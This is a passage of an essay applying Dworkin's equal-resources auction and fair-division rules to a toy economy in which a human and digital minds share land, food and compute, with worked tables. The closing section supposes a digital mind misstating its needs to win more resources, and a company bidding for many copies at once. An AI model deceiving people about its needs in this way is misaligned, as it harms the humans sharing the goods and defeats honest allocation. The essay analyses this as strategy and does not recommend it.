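| After, with an equal split of every good | 12.5 | 25 |

The human would lose just as much if engineers halved the digital mind's need for compute instead. Making digital minds more efficient would entitle them to more land.

Keeping the old supply as the reference protects the human. *Fair Allocation Rules* explains that nobody loses when supply grows if the reference bundle stays fixed. But the digital mind would then get 20 units of life, less than the 25 it could have with half of everything. Giving it 25 would take 25 units of living space and leave the human at most 18.75 units of life. Ghodsi and colleagues note that no efficient rule can both guarantee everyone the worth of an equal split and ensure that nobody loses when supply grows.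 Moulin and Thomson proved in 1988 that the conflict remains even if the guarantee is a tiny share of the supply.

Someone also has to choose the fixed reference. A reference from before anyone built digital minds would contain plenty of land and food but little compute. With (100, 100, 25, 25) as the reference and the original supply of 100 units of each good, equal scores would give the human 23.5 units of life and the digital mind 5.9.

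The current supply is no more neutral, because people decided what to produce. Doubling living space and food instead of compute would have the opposite effect, raising the human to 33.3 units and lowering the digital mind to 16.7. But building processors is much easier than creating land, so growth is likely to favour digital minds. A company that owned digital minds could increase their claim to land by building more processors, even if some stayed switched off.

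One response is to consider who supplied the goods. Parkes and colleagues allow each claimant a weight for each good, based on how much of it that claimant contributed. Suppose the human and the digital mind each contributed half of the original supply. If the human also contributed the extra compute, the weighted rule would leave both at 20 units of life. If the digital mind contributed it, the human would again fall to 16.7 and the digital mind would rise to 33.3. The weights therefore protect the human only if the human owned the new processors, and that ownership is an input to the rule.

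## Dividing by auction instead of by index

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a way to divide unlike goods without anyone choosing weights or a reference bundle. *Equality, Resources and Primary Goods* (May, 1995) describes his thought experiment. Shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island with plenty of resources and agree to divide everything equally. They accept what Dworkin calls the envy test, which says a division is unequal if anyone would prefer somebody else's bundle to their own.

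They hold an auction to pass the test. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells to use as money. The auctioneer sorts the island's resources into lots, and anyone who wants only part of a lot can have it split. The auctioneer proposes prices and keeps adjusting them until exactly one bidder wants each lot. The sale goes ahead only when nobody wants to change the lots or the prices.

The more other people want a lot, the more a bidder has to pay for it. Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2019), a set of course notes, gives the example of a tiny apartment in Manhattan that is worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming. Unlike buyers in an ordinary market, everyone in the auction starts with the same budget.

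### Equal budgets in the four-goods example

Economists call the intended outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It consists of prices and a division of the goods that meet two conditions:

- Each bidder has the bundle it likes best among all those it can afford with an equal budget.
- Bidders want exactly the available amount of every good that has a price. Any good that is left over is free.

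*Fair Allocation Rules* defines the same outcome without tokens. With *n* bidders, total supply Ω and price list *p*, each bidder can spend *p*·Ω/*n*, the value of an equal share of everything. Nobody can end up worse off than with an equal split, because everybody can buy an equal share.

Suppose the human and the digital mind each have 100 tokens to spend on living space, food, compute and storage, and there are 100 units of each resource. Food and storage are free because there is more than enough of both. If space and compute cost 1 token per unit, a unit of the human's life costs 5 tokens (4 for space and 1 for compute), and so does a unit of the digital mind's (1 for space and 4 for compute). Each can afford 20 units of life, so the human buys 80 units of space and 20 of compute, and the digital mind buys 20 of space and 80 of compute. This uses up all the space and compute, and it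 is the same division that dominant resource fairness gave.

The human and the digital mind could also reach this division by trading. If each started with 50 units of every resource, the human would swap 30 units of compute for 30 of living space, and take 30 units of food that the digital mind has no use for.

When needs are in fixed proportions, this division also maximises the product of everyone's units of life, which here is 20 × 20 = 400. Doubling the length of one mind's unit would halve the product for every possible division, so the best division would stay the same. Computer scientists call maximising this product proportional fairness, and consider it as an alternative to dominant resource fairness.

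### Whether the auction follows from the envy test

In *Dworkin's auction*, Heath (2004) objects that Dworkin presents the auction and the envy test as conceptually connected when they are not. The illustration supports this objection. If the human and the digital mind swapped purchases, each bundle would still be worth 100 tokens, but both would want their old bundles back, so equal value doesn't guarantee that a division passes the envy test. A division can also pass the test without an auction, as an equal split of every good does.

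The envy test also permits very unequal divisions. The digital mind could take enough for 25 units of life, which uses up all the compute, and leave the human with zero units. The human would not envy the digital mind, because a bundle with no food is useless to a human. At the other extreme, the human could have 23.5 units and the digital mind 5.9. If the human had any more, the digital mind would prefer the human's bundle. Every efficient division between these extremes is envy-free.

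Dworkin can reply that this is why he needs the auction. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains, he thought the envy test was too weak by itself, so he added equal numbers of tokens and prices that clear the market. The resulting division passes the envy test because anyone who preferred another bidder's bundle could have bought it instead. The entry suggests that one could go further and treat equal wealth in a free market as itself the standard of justice.

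This reply seems right, but it means equal budgets need their own justification, since the envy test alone does not require them. Dworkin clearly thought they mattered, because he remarked that the auction "would have no appeal" if the immigrants had arrived with different amounts of money (quoted by Williams and Otsuka in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*).

Heath adds that the auction works only under highly idealised conditions, so it does not create a presumption in favour of real markets. A human and a digital mind who accepted the auction as fair could still object to dividing land and compute under today's prices and distribution of wealth.

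Even with equal budgets, the auction may not have a unique result. In an example from the Pomona College notes, Bob and John divide eggs and wine. At one set of prices, Bob gets 4 baskets of eggs and 1 bottle of wine, and John gets 2 baskets and 5 bottles. At another, Bob gets 4 baskets and 2 bottles, and John gets 2 baskets and 4 bottles. Both results pass the envy test, but Bob and John disagree about which is better. This problem doesn't arise for the human and the digital mind because they need resources in fixed proportions, so only one combination of lives maximises the product.

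### Copying the digital mind

If the digital mind is copied once and each of the three minds gets 100 tokens, the price of compute rises to about 2.33 tokens and the price of living space falls to 0.67, so compute costs 3.5 times as much as space. Food and storage are still free. A unit of the human's life costs 4 × 0.67 + 2.33 = 5 tokens, as before, so the human still gets 20 units. A unit of a digital mind's life now costs 0.67 + 4 × 2.33 = 10 tokens, so each of the two digital minds gets 10 units.

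Trade makes it easier to see why the human loses nothing. An equal split would now give each mind only 33.3 units of each good. But the two copies are so short of compute that they will give the human 46.7 units of living space for 13.3 units of compute. The human again ends up with 80 units of living space and 20 of compute.

Equal dominant shares would instead give each of the three minds 11.1 units of life. Compute would run out when each mind had 44% of the good it uses most, leaving a third of the living space empty. The human would get 8.9 fewer units than in the auction, and each copy would get only 1.1 more.

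More copies eventually do affect the human:

| Digital minds | Price of compute ÷ price of space | Human's life (auction) | Each digital mind's life (auction) | Everyone's life (equal dominant shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 11 | 20 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 4 | space is free | 20 | 5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | space is free | 9.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

As long as space and compute both have a price, bidders must use up all of both, which requires 20 units of human life and 20 units of digital life in total, however many digital minds share the digital units. Once there are four digital minds, the price of space falls to zero, so everyone spends their whole budget on compute and gets the same amount. The human then does better than the digital minds only in that a unit of human life takes a quarter as much compute as a unit of digital life.

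### How far the result depends on needs

The first few copies don't harm the human because the human and the copies mostly want different resources. If a unit of human life took 4 units of compute instead of 1, compute would be the only scarce resource. The human and one digital mind would then get 12.5 units of life each, and one copy of the digital mind would cut everyone to 8.3. Equal dominant shares would give the same results.

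The auction can also be worse for the human. Suppose there is one digital mind again, but the supply of compute doubles to 200. Equal dominant shares, with the new supply as reference, gave the human 16.7 units of life and the digital mind 33.3. The auction gives them 14.3 and 42.9. Compute is now free, so the digital mind can spend 71% of its budget on living space, up from 20%, and outbids the human for some of it.

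Adding a bidder can even help the human. Suppose a second digital mind runs on machines in orbit and needs 4 units of compute per unit of life, but no living space or storage. With the original supplies and equal budgets, the human's life rises from 20 units to 22.6. The newcomer drives up the price of compute, so the first digital mind can afford less of it and needs less space for its machines. The first digital mind's life falls from 20 units to 9.4.

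If the newcomer then left and gave back its share, the human would lose 2.6 units of life. Ghodsi and colleagues count such results against equal incomes because they think nobody should be worse off when another user leaves a computing cluster and frees its resources. Dominant resource fairness meets this condition if everyone needs some of every resource, but competitive equilibrium from equal incomes does not.

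### Who gets a budget

To give bidders equal budgets, the auctioneer must first decide who counts as a bidder. Brown faces a similar choice in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, which extends Dworkin's auction to the whole world. In his version, survivors from every nation flee an alien attack and land on a small planet, where the auctioneer could give clamshells either to individuals or to representatives of nations. Brown chooses individuals, partly because of the envy test.

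The same reasoning favours giving each copy its own budget. Suppose ten copies of a digital mind shared a single budget equal to the human's. The human would keep 20 units of life and each copy would get 2. But the human's bundle would give a copy 5 units of life, so every copy would envy the human. Separate budgets remove the envy, but they reduce the human's life to 9.1 units and raise the copies' combined total only from 20 to 22.7.

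Giving each copy a separate budget also lets whoever makes copies create new claims. One could require a digital mind that copies itself to support the copies from its own share, since Dworkin holds people responsible for their choices, including gambles that turn out badly. But the copies, like children born after the survivors' auction, did not choose to exist. We can't avoid the question by dividing everything once and ignoring later arrivals. Dworkin rejected "starting-gate" theories, which require equality at the beginning and accept whatever happens afterwards, though he didn't call for regular new auctions.

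Equal budgets might also be unfair to a mind with unusually expensive needs. Dworkin thought people should pay for their own expensive tastes but be compensated for disabilities. He proposed estimating how much insurance the average person would buy if everyone had the same known risk of a disability, then using taxes to pay that amount to people who have the disability. Williams and Otsuka disagree about whether this is enough. Otsuka argues that someone who goes blind with only partial insurance will still envy people who can see. Dworkin replies that equality requires people to face risks on equal terms, not to have equal outcomes.

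Insurance would be harder to arrange between a human and a digital mind. To decide how much cover to buy against needing food or compute, a bidder would have to imagine being each kind of mind and judge how bad a shortage would be. Harsanyi's chooser faced the same comparison. The "average" bidder's decision would also depend on how many of the bidders were digital.

### What was made before the bidding

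The auction takes the goods on sale as given, and Dworkin saw that this could be unfair. In one of his examples, the person dividing up the island trades all its resources to a neighbouring island for plovers' eggs and claret. A survivor who hates both will not envy anyone's share but will still feel cheated.

A choice between farmland and data centres raises the same problem. Suppose there are 200 building sites, each of which can supply either one unit of food or one unit of compute. The original example had 100 of each. Here are the results of the auction if somebody made a different choice before the bidding began, with living space and storage unchanged:

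| What bidders find on sale | Human's life | Digital mind's life |
|---|---|---|
| 100 food, 100 compute | 20 | 20 |
| 20 food, 180 compute | 5 | 43.8 |
| No food, 200 compute | 0 | 50 |
| 180 food, 20 compute | 10 | 2.5 |

In every row, the two have equal budgets and neither envies the other, but in the third row the human has 100 tokens and nothing worth buying. Splitting the lots does not help once the goods have been made, because no share of a data centre contains food.

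Dworkin's remedy is to auction the island's original resources, in lots as small as anyone wants, before anybody has converted them into something else. In the example, the auctioneer would sell the 200 empty sites. The human would then get 18.2 units of life and the digital mind 27.3, and they would use about 73 sites for food and 127 for compute. This is an improvement because neither party can starve the other by deciding beforehand what to build. The auction also shows that the original mix was not neutral, because it included 20 units of food that nobody ate and could have been compute instead.

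Even the price of raw materials depends on what people can make from them. Brown's example is silicon, whose value reflects the demand for computer chips and other technology. Suppose engineers learn to fit two units of compute on a site. An auction of empty sites would then give the human 14.3 units of life and the digital mind 42.9. The human would lose almost 4 units of life because of an invention that someone else may have made, just as a larger supply of compute hurt the human earlier.

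Dworkin would probably call this bad luck, not injustice. As May explains, he treats other people's tastes and the available raw materials as background facts, so someone who wants what everyone else wants, or what the island doesn't have, has no claim to compensation. Dworkin argues that these facts determine what each resource is worth, and that compensating people for them would leave us without a measure of an equal share. This is a good reason within his theory, but it doesn't give a human any reason to accept a world in which most demand comes from digital minds.

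Brown discusses a case from the philosopher Avery Kolers. Suppose the world's land had been auctioned in 1930. The Bedouin want to keep moving through the Arabian desert and have no interest in the oil under it. To keep their land they would have to outbid everyone who wants the oil, and might have to become oil workers to pay for it. Brown suggests that the auctioneer offer some desert lots with ordinary ownership rights and others with restrictions on drilling. Oil companies would have little reason to bid for the restricted lots, so the Bedouin could afford them.

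The equivalent for humans would be farmland on which nobody may build a data centre. If half the 200 sites carried this restriction, the auction would again give the human and the digital mind 20 units of life each. But each restriction that makes food cheaper for the human makes compute more expensive for the digital mind, so the auctioneer needs some idea of a fair result before deciding how many sites to restrict.

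Dworkin's survivors were already alive when they reached the island, but a digital mind can bid only if someone has built hardware to run it. An auction held before anyone built computers would therefore have only human bidders, while one held afterwards would start from earlier decisions about how much hardware to build and how many minds to run on it.

### Misstating needs

Users can also sometimes get more from the auction by lying about their needs. With equal incomes, the second user in Ghodsi and colleagues' standard example gets about 55% of the processors by telling the truth, but 60% by claiming to need 2 gigabytes of memory per task instead of 1.

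The digital mind could do the same by claiming that a unit of its life takes 2 units of living space instead of 1. Space would then cost five times as much as compute. The human could afford only 14.3 units of life and would need less compute, which would leave more for the digital mind. The digital mind's actual life would rise from 20 units to 21.4, even though it would spend 71% of its budget on space and leave half of that space empty. Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie would reduce its life to 16.7 units.

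In an auction with thousands of independent bidders, one false claim would hardly change the prices. But copies of a digital mind may not bid independently. If one company reported the needs of all the copies, it could move prices as much as a single very large bidder, even though each copy had the same budget as every other bidder.
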